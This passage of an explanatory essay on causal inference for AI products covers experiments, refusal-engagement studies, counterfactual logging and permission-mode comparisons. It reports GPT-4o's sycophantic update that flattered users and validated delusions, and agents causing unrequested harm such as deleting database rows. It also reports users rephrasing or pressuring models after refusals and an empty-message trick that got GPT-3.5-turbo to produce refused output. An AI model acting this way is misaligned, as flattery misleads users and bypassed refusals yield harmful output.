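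The formula assumes that sessions are independent. But someone who never makes backups may lose data several times, so 20 sessions by one person carry less information than 20 sessions by 20 people. If the company assigns each user to one mode, it must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions by the same user. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the experiment needs about 100,000 sessions per group, from 5,000 users.

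Randomizing each session separately would avoid most of this increase. But the agent would then sometimes ask the same user for permission in the morning and not in the afternoon, and a user waiting for a prompt that never came could lose data because of the inconsistency alone. According to Kohavi and Longbotham, most experimenters randomize by user instead, partly to keep the product consistent for each person.

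### Designs for a live product

Large online services often release a feature in stages. Kohavi and colleagues describe raising the share of users who have it from 1% to 5% and then 10%, while software recalculates the main measures every 15 minutes or so and stops the release if they worsen too much. Each stage is an experiment if the company randomly chooses the order in which users get the feature. Starting with enthusiasts brings back the confounding, because they differ from other users.

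The analyst still needs to compare users over the same period. Suppose auto-run has no effect on losses, but an unrelated repair halves the loss rate from 10 to 5 per 10,000 sessions between the first week and the second, while auto-run's share of sessions grows from 10% to 50%. With 100,000 sessions a week, the two-week totals are 35 losses in 60,000 auto-run sessions (5.8 per 10,000) and 115 in 140,000 ask-first sessions (8.2 per 10,000). Auto-run appears to cut the risk by 29%, but only because most of its sessions came after the repair. Comparing the modes within each week removes this error.

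After the release, the company can keep a small random group without the feature for several months. This holdback group helps detect harms that build up slowly, since most online experiments last only a week or a few weeks. The uneven split reduces statistical power, so the experiment needs more sessions. With 5% of sessions held back in ask-first mode, detecting the difference between 9.2 and 4.6 would take about 377,000 sessions, compared with 102,000 for an even split, but only 19,000 of the 377,000 would go without auto-run.

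#### Random encouragement

Sometimes everyone already has access to a feature, and the company doesn't want to take it away. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* discusses this situation. The company can instead encourage a random half of its users to try the feature, for example with a message recommending auto-run. The message then serves as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who uses the feature and affects the outcome in no other way. With Z = 1 for users who receive the message and Z = 0 for the rest, the estimate is:

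Effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0])

The numerator is the message's effect on losses, and the denominator is its effect on auto-run use. Suppose people who received the message use auto-run in 30% of sessions and have 5.98 losses per 10,000 sessions, while people who didn't receive it use auto-run in 10% and have 5.06 losses per 10,000. The message caused 0.92 extra losses per 10,000 sessions by moving 20% of sessions into auto-run, so auto-run must have caused 0.92 / 0.2 = 4.6 extra losses per 10,000 sessions that the message moved.

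*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, sets out the assumptions behind this division:

- The company must choose the recipients at random.
- The message must not put anyone off auto-run who would otherwise have used it. The textbook calls this monotonicity.
- The message must affect losses only by changing who uses auto-run, which is the exclusion restriction. A message that also advised people to make a backup would break it, because losses would fall even among people who stayed in ask-first mode.

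Under these assumptions, people who would have made the same choice with or without the message add nothing to the numerator, so the estimate describes only the people the message persuaded. In the example, it equals the average effect over everyone because the invented figures give persuaded users the same mix of stakes as users overall. But real users who respond to the message might do safer or riskier work than the rest.

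Measuring harm through encouragement also takes many more sessions than direct assignment. To detect a difference of 0.92 per 10,000, the company would need about a million sessions in each group, twenty times as many, and even more if the message were weaker.

The same formula works when the company randomises access but lets people choose whether to use the feature. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service staff access to an AI assistant, whose suggestions they could use, edit or ignore. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't gives the effect of offering the assistant. Dividing that effect by the difference in use between the two groups gives the effect of using the assistant, for the staff who used it because they had access.

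### Objections to experiments

Critics object that online platforms experiment on people without meaningful consent or oversight. In response to this criticism, Milli (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, examines whether comparing users who made their own choices could replace experiments, and finds that it was a poor substitute on Twitter. Kohavi and Longbotham reply to the critics that if a company could release a change to everyone without an experiment, it should be able to try the change on some users first. This is a good reply when the company would otherwise release the feature to everyone, since a full release exposes more people and reveals less about the effect. It doesn't show that either the release or the experiment is acceptable.

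Kohavi and Longbotham also cite the medical principle of equipoise, which requires experts to be genuinely uncertain about which option is better. Once a company has strong evidence that auto-run doubles the risk of losing data, it would struggle to justify assigning the feature to people who never asked for it.

A better design would randomise only users who have asked for auto-run, giving it to half of them immediately and to the rest a month later. The company would explain the random assignment and obtain their consent. This would measure the effect on people who want the feature, which is often the effect that matters. The company can also limit the harm by assigning auto-run to only 5% of sessions. It would then need about 700,000 sessions in total, but only 35,000 in auto-run, and should expect about 16 extra losses instead of 23. Some experiments would still be unacceptable. Kireyev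 notes that to measure the effect of refusals, a company would have to deliberately comply with risky requests that its model would normally refuse.

Others object that assigned use is artificial. A person whom the company has put in auto-run mode may watch the agent more closely than someone who chose it in order to stop watching. Some participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial likewise received set topics for their daily conversations. Randomizing who gets access or encouragement avoids much of this problem because users still decide whether to use the feature. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which firms gave selected workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, but did not require them to use it.

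Effects between users, such as damage to a shared repository, are a problem for experiments as well as logs. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of a new feature that crashes a shared machine. The crash also affects users without the feature, so the two groups may look equally bad. Assigning whole teams to a mode keeps most such damage within one group, but it requires more sessions. With 200 sessions per team and a correlation of 0.01 between sessions in the same team, each group needs about three times as many sessions, or about 150,000.

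People outside the company that makes a model often can't run the experiment they want. Kireyev points out that a business using the model through a fixed interface can't control how readily it refuses, and switching providers would also change the model's ability, style, speed and cost. The business can still randomise whatever its own software controls, which may include whether an agent asks before running a command. Academic researchers can recruit volunteers, but they can seldom recruit enough to study rare harms.

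A new experiment can't answer questions about versions that a company has already released without one. But a company that withholds each release from a random group will have the evidence when a question arises later. Kireyev, whose own method relies on logs, still prefers an experiment for estimating effects on a whole population when a company can run one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

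Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the outcomes the company measures. In the Alibaba experiment, the assistant raised customers' average ratings, which alone would have suggested success, but Ni and colleagues found no significant change in how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the staff who had earned the highest ratings beforehand, ratings fell and more customers came back.

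OpenAI made a more serious mistake of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users through flattery and agreement. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

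OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals.

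Users did like the new version, so the experiment may well have measured what it was meant to measure. But the update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained partly to earn good ratings is likely to do well in a test that counts ratings, regardless of its other effects on people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the version won its A/B tests because users returned more often. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company that releases only changes that improve retention is in effect training its models for retention, even if nobody intends it.

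OpenAI later used the same kind of experiment to measure sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users with GPT-5's main model than with the latest GPT-4o. These figures describe the model's replies and don't show how many people made a bad decision or became more deluded after reading them. A small test that tracked those outcomes might include too few cases to compare.

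## The case for using chance already present in the system

Companies may not need a new experiment to get random assignment, because AI systems already make many choices by chance. If a model's random choice of words puts a warning in only one of two answers to the same request, the log contains a small experiment on warnings. Supporters of this third view want to combine thousands of such experiments.

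Refusals vary in this way, at least in small models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times each at several temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of the requests got different treatment across the five tries, such as a refusal once and partial help another time. At zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, the figure was still 5% to 12%, probably because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and inconsistent grading by the AI judge. In Llama 3.1 8B, outcomes were unstable for 89% of requests about copyrighted text but for none of the 15 about self-harm. Accidental experiments therefore provide the most information about borderline requests.

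### How RAW compares refused and answered requests

Kireyev uses this variation to estimate whether a refusal drives users away, with a method called RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"). A conversation counts as exposed if an AI judge classifies the model's first reply as a refusal. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message, the third in the conversation.

The data cover 15 models in three pools of English conversations: LMSYS-Chat-1M, ordinary WildChat traffic, and a WildChat sample enriched with risky prompts. Four models appear in two pools, giving 19 model-pool combinations, or "cells". The analysis keeps only opening prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, since models seldom refuse the rest. It describes each prompt by that score and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The central assumption is that among prompts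 with the same score and embedding, nothing affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user stays.

Kireyev estimates the effect in four ways:

- Score matching pairs each refused conversation with an answered one that has a similar moderation score.
- Near-duplicate matching also requires the two prompts to have similar embeddings.
- The main estimator is the doubly robust method, AIPW, applied to all the risky prompts.
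- A trimmed version leaves out conversations whose estimated chance of refusal was below 10% or above 90%.

Near-duplicate matching comes closest to an experiment. In one pair, Vicuna-13b received the same request for a violent gangster speech in two conversations. It refused in one, and the user left, but it complied in the other, and the user continued. Score matching is much looser. For example, it paired a request for Python code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.

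The stated target is the average effect on the refused, but the formula in the paper's main text is the one for the average effect over everyone. The two could differ considerably, since only 16% of conversations in the largest cell contain a refusal. An appendix works through that cell with a different formula, in which each refused conversation contributes:

(Y − μ₀(X)) / p

Here Y is 1 if the user continued, μ₀(X) is the predicted chance of continuing after an answer, and p is the share of conversations with a refusal. One user asked for a cartoon episode involving hypnosis, got a refusal and left. The predicted chance of continuing was 0.293, so the conversation contributes (0 − 0.293) / 0.163, about −1.80. This is the correct formula for the effect on the refused. With the matching terms for answered conversations, it reproduces the published result of −13.39 percentage points. The published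 figures therefore probably do estimate the stated target, although another appendix still refers readers to the formula in the main text.

### What RAW found

Thirteen cells had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. The table shows, in percentage points, how a refusal changed the share of users who continued.

| Model | Pool | Refusals | Main estimate (95% interval) | Near-duplicate pairs |
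|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b (base) | LMSYS | 1,226 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | +1.5 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 537 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 600 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 898 | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 540 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 978 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | −1.5 |
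| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | 2,613 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +7.0 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 1,952 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 766 | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 2,994 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | 884 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | 5,943 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 |
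| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | 2,311 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 |

In seven of the 13 cells, a refusal led to a loss of about 3 to 17 points. The other six intervals include zero. GPT-4.1-mini's excludes losses of one point or more, but GPT-4o-mini's on risky traffic includes a loss of 11 points.

Adjusting for differences between prompts changes the estimate a lot for some models. Among risky prompts, users whom Koala-13b refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users it answered, and the main estimator shrinks this gap to 3 points. Kireyev explains that refusals are concentrated on the riskiest prompts, whose senders tend to leave early whatever the model replies. But near-duplicate pairs give a gap of 10.6 points for the same model, so it is unclear how much of the original gap the prompts explain.

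The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal on general traffic and 2.9 on the risky sample. The loss therefore depends partly on who is asking, so a company can't look up its own figure in a table of models. It can run the method on its own log, where labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

The labels are imperfect. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89% of first replies. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with only the second judge's labels, six of the seven estimated effects remained clear, but the effect for Vicuna-13b fell from 7.1 points to 1.8, and its interval included zero.

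### How much of the estimate comes from chance

Chance alone decides between a refusal and an answer only when the prompt, the model version and the settings are identical. RAW's main estimator uses every risky prompt, identical or not, and relies on a statistical model to estimate each one's chance of refusal. In the largest cell, GPT-4-Turbo from November 2023, that model assigns a higher chance of refusal to a random refused conversation than to a random answered one 90% of the time. Much of the variation in refusals therefore comes from what people asked.

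The estimated probabilities are also rough. The hypnosis prompt appears word for word in ten conversations, nine of which contain a refusal. But the estimated chance of refusal is 0.56 for one copy and 0.50 for another, because the model was trained on a different part of the data for each estimate. RAW's main estimates are closer to an ordinary adjusted comparison than to an experiment, although sampling gives a better reason than usual to expect little confounding.

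Kireyev reports a stricter test for three cells, using only pairs with almost exactly the same wording. The estimated loss for GPT-4-Turbo from November 2023 is 11.7 points (95% interval 9.6 to 13.9), close to the main estimate of 13.4. For the January 2024 version, the loss is 3.3 points, a third of the main estimate, and the interval includes zero. GPT-3.5-turbo's apparent gain falls from 8.2 points to 4.1, and its interval also includes zero. The evidence that rests mostly on chance is therefore convincing only for the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo.

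Comparing sessions with identical prompts can still mislead if the same person sent both. In these three cells, the same user sent both prompts in 77% to 84% of the near-duplicate pairs. Someone who gets a refusal may open a new chat, paste the prompt again and continue once the model answers. The log then shows one session that ended after a refusal and another that continued after an answer, although the user never left the service. This breaks the condition that one session's exposure must not affect another's outcome.

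Pairing each refused prompt with another user's prompt avoids that problem. The estimated penalties for the two GPT-4-Turbo versions then rise to 27.6 and 10.1 points, so resubmission can't easily explain them. But the prompts in these pairs are less alike, which makes hidden differences in wording more likely.

A small difference in wording can greatly change how often a model refuses. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked models to produce misleading arguments about 80 claims. GPT-5.5 refused 33% of the plain requests, all of the requests that began by mentioning a political campaign, and none of those that asked for examples for a debate coach's students. In a long prompt, one added sentence might barely change the embedding. If campaign workers also give up less easily than students, RAW would attribute that difference between users to the refusal.

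Settings and dates are smaller worries in WildChat. Nearly all its conversations used a temperature of 1.0. GPT-4-Turbo's refusal rate rose from 8% to 25% between November 2023 and March 2024, but adding the date to the adjustment changed the estimates by at most 0.13 points. The same check isn't possible for the LMSYS log, which has neither dates nor temperatures.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

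Kireyev uses Rosenbaum bounds to measure the threat from unrecorded differences. The calculation starts with matched pairs of one refused and one answered conversation. Without a hidden confounder, both conversations in a pair were equally likely to be refused. The bounds allow a hidden factor to multiply one conversation's odds of refusal by up to Γ (gamma).

Only pairs in which exactly one user left are informative. If refusals had no effect, the user who left would be the refused one with a probability of at most Γ / (1 + Γ). Suppose the refused user left in 70 of 100 such pairs. With Γ = 1 we would expect 50, so 70 would be very surprising. With Γ = 1.5 we would expect at most 60, and the probability of 70 or more would be at most about 2.5%. With Γ = 2 that probability could be more than 25%. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.6, so a hidden factor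 of that strength could explain it.

Kireyev treats a threshold of 3 or more as strong. Six of the 13 cells exceed 3, but this count is generous because it uses whichever matching method gives the higher threshold in each cell. Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic exceed 3 only with score matching, which exaggerates the cost when prompts differ in content, and their main estimates don't differ clearly from zero. Vicuna-33b's highest threshold also comes from score matching. The other three exceed 3 with near-duplicate pairs: GPT-4 from March 2023 at 6.3, GPT-4-Turbo from November 2023 at 3.3, and GPT-4o on general traffic at 3.2.

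A threshold of 3 would be reassuring if hidden differences in prompts had only modest effects on refusal. In Kanke's experiment, one sentence changed the odds of refusal by far more than a factor of 3. But such a difference could overturn the result only if the embedding did not capture it and it also affected whether users stay.

### Repeated users and the margin of error

Refusals seem to increase engagement substantially only in the GPT-3.5-turbo cell, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the analyst treats repeated users. If every conversation were independent, the 95% interval would run from +6.0 to +10.3 points. But 76% of the conversations come from people who appear more than once. Clustering by user, which allows for similarities among one person's conversations, multiplies the standard error by 6.55 and widens the interval to −5.9 to +22.2. The effective sample size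 shrinks by the square of that factor, so the 29,936 conversations give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

Clustering standard errors can make a confidence interval too wide. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that analysts should cluster if they sampled only some of the groups, or if members of a group tended to get the same treatment. In one simulation, the sample included about 100,000 people from all 100 groups, and a separate coin toss decided each person's treatment. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100, even though the smaller figure was correct.

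The company has two good reasons to cluster RAW's results by user. A person who pastes the same jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) 20 times will tend to get many refusals, so refusals aren't independent coin tosses. The company also wants to know about future users, who aren't in the log. Without these two reasons, it wouldn't need to cluster here either. The LMSYS data have no user identifiers, so Kireyev groups near-identical prompts instead, which can't account for one person sending several different requests.

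### Systems that refuse too predictably

RAW also needs overlap, which Llama-2-13b-chat largely lacked. The estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of its risky prompts. Its estimated loss of 24.5 points had an interval 23 points wide. Kireyev concedes that the models a company most wants to examine may be the hardest to measure.

Some newer systems' decisions vary little when the same prompt is repeated. Kanke gave GPT-5.5 each of 1,200 prompts five times at a temperature of 1.0, and it made the same decision all five times for 92.5% of them. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), which tests models on sorting search results, reports that GPT-6 Luna refused 142 of 6,003 queries and refused each of those 142 again on all four retries. However, the order of the search results did affect which queries it refused. A company could therefore recover some chance variation by shuffling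 the order at random and recording it.

Refusals may also come from software outside the model. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. All four Anthropic models refused every time, and the refusals came from content filters around the models. If a filter always blocks a prompt, there are no answered conversations to compare with the refusals, even if the model itself would have answered or refused at random.

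### Why disengagement is not harm

RAW measures whether people keep talking, which may be a poor indicator of harm. If a user asks for help with a crime, gets a refusal and leaves, they have disengaged, but the refusal may have done what the company wanted. Users who keep talking after a refusal may be trying to get around it.

Kireyev had an AI judge classify what users wrote after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. Only 6.5% of messages after an answer used such tactics. In the GPT-3.5-turbo cell, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused. Higher engagement in that cell could therefore mean more harmful output.

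The same design could measure a harmful outcome, such as whether the user eventually got dangerous instructions, but rare harms would require very large logs. The experiment on auto-run needed about 102,000 sessions in total. If only 7.5% of sessions could have gone either way, as with GPT-5.5's refusals, the log would have to contain about 1.4 million sessions to supply 102,000 of them. Even that figure assumes that the analyst can identify those sessions and that both outcomes were equally likely in each.

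### Recording the answer that was not shown

Kireyev had to estimate each conversation's chance of refusal from other conversations, but a company that plans ahead can record that chance directly. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose adding to the log of each interaction an alternative that the system could have shown but didn't, and the ratio of the alternative's probability to the probability of what the user saw. They call the result "logged counterfactual exposures".

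If R is that ratio, the probability of the reply shown, given the two candidates, is P = 1 / (1 + R). The analyst keeps only the pairs in which one reply has the feature and the other doesn't, and calculates:

Estimated effect = (1/n) Σ [V·Y / P − (1 − V)·Y / P]

Here n is the number of such pairs, V is 1 if the reply shown had the feature, and Y is the outcome. The weights work like propensity-score weights, except that the system supplies the probability, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it from recorded confounders.

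Suppose a coding agent drafts two replies to every request, one that warns the user to make a backup and one that doesn't, and picks one at random. It picks the warning with probability 0.8 when the conversation suggests high stakes and 0.2 when it suggests low stakes. The company logs both drafts and their probabilities, but not the stakes. Assume the warning halves the risk of losing data.

| Stakes (not logged) | Reply shown | P | Sessions | Losses | Weighted losses |
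|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Warning | 0.2 | 20,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Low | No warning | 0.8 | 80,000 | 16 | 20 |
| High | Warning | 0.8 | 80,000 | 80 | 100 |
| High | No warning | 0.2 | 20,000 | 40 | 200 |

Without weights, there are 82 losses in 100,000 sessions with a warning and 56 in 100,000 without, so the warning seems to increase the risk by 46%. In a low-stakes session that showed the warning, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so P is 0.2 and the session's weight is 1 / P = 5. Weighting every session this way gives 110 losses with the warning and 220 without. Dividing by all 200,000 sessions gives 5.5 and 11 losses per 10,000, and these rates correctly show that the warning halves the risk.

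The analyst does not need to know the stakes, and unrecorded differences in skill or backup habits do not bias the result, because both drafts were meant for the same user in the same session and only chance decided between them. The analyst does have to leave out pairs in which both drafts contain a warning or neither does. Comparing the two-warning pairs with the no-warning pairs would bring the confounding back, since the agent may draft two warnings only for its most careless users.

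#### Getting the probabilities right

In the example, the two drafts exist before the agent chooses. A company could instead ask the model for a second reply after showing the first. Athey and colleagues suggest recording the probability the model gave each reply and dividing it by the sum of the two. These weights would be wrong if the second reply were an independent draw from the same model with the same settings. The chance of drawing reply A and then reply B is p(A) × p(B), the same as the chance of drawing B and then A. Given these two replies, each was equally likely to be the one shown, so P is 0.5.

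Generating a second reply for every request would double the cost of using the model, but the company could do it later for a sample of sessions. It could also rerun each stored prompt many times on the same model version to find out how often a warning appears. If some reruns include a warning and others don't, the session is weighted by the inverse of the share of reruns that matched the user's original reply in having or lacking a warning.

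With a fixed number of reruns, these weights would be too large on average. Athey and colleagues avoid this by rerunning until the kind of reply the user saw has come up a set number of times. If it takes 25 reruns to get five warnings, a session with a warning gets a weight of 25 / 5 = 5. They also suggest checking whether the reruns match the original system. Where 30% of reruns contain a warning, about 30% of the original replies should too.

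#### What the average effect means

The result is an average over users and over the pairs of replies the system happened to produce. Athey and colleagues call it a "conditional treatment-averaged causal effect". It includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the feature. If replies with a backup warning also contain safer commands, the estimate combines both effects, and adding a warning to an otherwise unchanged reply might have a smaller effect.

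Athey and colleagues argue that a company needs the combined effect when it decides whether to steer its system towards a feature. That is reasonable if the company would choose the draft with the warning whenever the two differ. An instruction to warn everybody is a bigger change. It could produce different warnings, and it would affect sessions in which the model never warned before. The pairs provide no evidence about those sessions.

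### Which features chance can reach

Sampling can vary any property of a reply, such as its tone, its length, whether it contains a warning, or whether an agent proposes to delete a folder or rename it. It can also vary whether an agent asks before running a dangerous command, if the model itself makes that decision. The comparison is cleanest for the first reply. After that, the conversations diverge, and a later reply may differ because of what the user said in between, so RAW examines nothing past the third message.

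Some systems also make larger choices at random. A router might send a small share of queries to a randomly chosen model to learn which performs best. If the log records the probabilities, an analyst can use those queries to compare the models.

Auto-run is different because the user switched it on. Running the same prompt again might produce a safer command, but the agent would still have permission to execute it without asking. An analyst could learn which commands cause losses in auto-run mode, but not how many of those losses the user would have prevented if the agent had asked first.

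## Whether logs record why a user had the feature

Users choose whether to switch on auto-run. Supporters of adjustment think a detailed log usually records enough of their reasons, but supporters of experiments think the most important reasons often go unrecorded.

### Who lets an agent act without asking

At least five things plausibly influence the choice, and they don't all distort the comparison in the same direction.

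| Reason for choosing auto-run | Likely distortion |
|---|---|
| Experience: practised users trust the agent more | Auto-run looks too safe, because these users also make fewer mistakes |
| Stakes: users switch it on where there is little to lose | Auto-run looks too safe |
| Task length: approving hundreds of steps is tedious | Auto-run looks too dangerous, because a long task has more chances to go wrong |
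| Employer policy: cautious employers lock it off | Too safe if those employers run the riskiest systems, too dangerous if they also keep the best backups |
| Intent: someone planning a big clean-up wants no interruptions | Too dangerous, because a mass deletion can easily include a file the user wanted |

The best evidence on the role of experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn approval off entirely. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks the experienced users had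 moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. If so, many sessions with approval turned off have an unusually capable supervisor, and in a simple comparison the effect of the supervisor's skill would look like an effect of the mode.

Experience alone probably can't distort the comparison much. Suppose half of all sessions come from new users, who choose auto-run 20% of the time, and half from experienced users, who choose it 40% of the time. Suppose also that auto-run has no effect on the risk of losing data. If new users lose data twice as often as experienced users in either mode, auto-run would appear to cut the risk by 15%. If they lose data ten times as often, the apparent cut would be 35%. Stakes distorted the comparison far more in the running example, where they made a doubling of the risk look like a halving.

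Skill at the particular task may matter more than the number of past sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and uses a model to rate each user's expertise from the transcript. A typical prompt from an expert set off 12 actions, versus five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Failing at a task differs from losing data, but people who steer an agent well probably do both less often.

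Long and complicated tasks distort the harm rate in the opposite direction from user experience. On Anthropic's API, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. If so, the two distortions would occur together, and an analyst who adjusted for experience but had no record of complexity could end up further from the truth than one who adjusted for neither.

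An employer can decide for its users whether a feature is on. Garner Health, for example, made an automatic mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A company-wide default makes differences between colleagues less of a concern, but an analyst who compares Garner Health with a company that kept manual approval still has to account for the other differences between the two companies.

#### Anthropic's comparison of permission modes

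Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses the company's own logs to compare harm under different permissions. In auto mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the mode is more cautious than the auto-run of the running example. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional, and kept those that its safety systems had flagged for review. It then used a model to look for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

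Users' choices could account for much of this gap. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Users who follow that advice choose manual approval for work that could do serious harm and auto mode for work that couldn't. The article mentions no adjustment for the kind of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so neither is the rate of harm across all sessions in a mode.

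A separate test gives a better reason to think that auto mode is safer than the average user. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode's software stopped 937 (89%). Both judged the same commands, so the choice of mode can't explain the difference. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own database was at risk.

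Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), which it attributes to fewer interruptions. Fewer interruptions may explain part of the difference, but people who adopt such a mode early were probably busy programmers already.

The mode recorded in the log can be misleading. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and those rules apply in manual mode. If an analyst classified every manual-mode session as "ask-first", the group being compared with auto-run would include sessions in which the agent also ran commands without asking.

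### Voice and emotional conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's studies with the MIT Media Lab provide the clearest evidence that users' choice of a feature can distort an AI company's logs, because the researchers examined the same feature in logs and in a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examines whether talking to ChatGPT aloud leads people to have more emotional conversations than typing does. The researchers built 25 automatic classifiers for emotional cues. Each prompts a language model to judge, for example, whether the user is seeking support or whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name.

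The researchers ran these classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, and most fired between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. With so many conversations, chance can't explain ratios that large. A company with only this log might well have concluded that its voice feature was making users emotionally attached to the AI.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional personality. They also assigned each person to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

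The excess of emotional cues in voice did not reappear. The classifiers for the assistant's messages detected cues more often in the text group than in either voice group. The assistant gave more cues with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but users didn't clearly respond with more of their own. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint summary of the work, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, also reports more emotional cues among text users, averaged across messages. Phang and colleagues infer that the earlier excess arose because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

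An analyst could not have corrected for this using the log. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT didn't collect users' gender or previous familiarity with AI, both of which are easy to ask about. A wish for company is harder to record. An analyst could try to guess it from the emotional content of the conversation, but that content is the outcome under study.

#### Weaknesses of the trial

The trial is an imperfect benchmark for the logs because only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished it. Losing people before they were assigned to a group only limits whom the results describe, but losing them afterwards could have undone the balance that random assignment created. For instance, people who disliked talking to a computer might have quit the voice groups, while people who found typing dull quit the text group. The nine groups ended with similar numbers of people, 109 on average and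 99 in the smallest, so dropout rates probably didn't differ much between them, but the kinds of people who dropped out still could have.

The conditions also differed from ordinary use. Two-thirds of the groups had set topics, and nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. The researchers couldn't switch text off, so people in the voice groups could still type, which would make the groups more alike. But a true 3- to 10-fold effect should still have been detectable unless the voice groups hardly spoke. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect of that size on typical users.

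A trial with about 330 people in each mode gives weaker evidence about unusual users than about typical ones. In the logs, most heavy users of voice almost never triggered a given classifier, but a small number triggered it in more than half their conversations. The trial would include few people like that, so voice could do them real harm without changing the average much.

### Adjusting for what the feature changed

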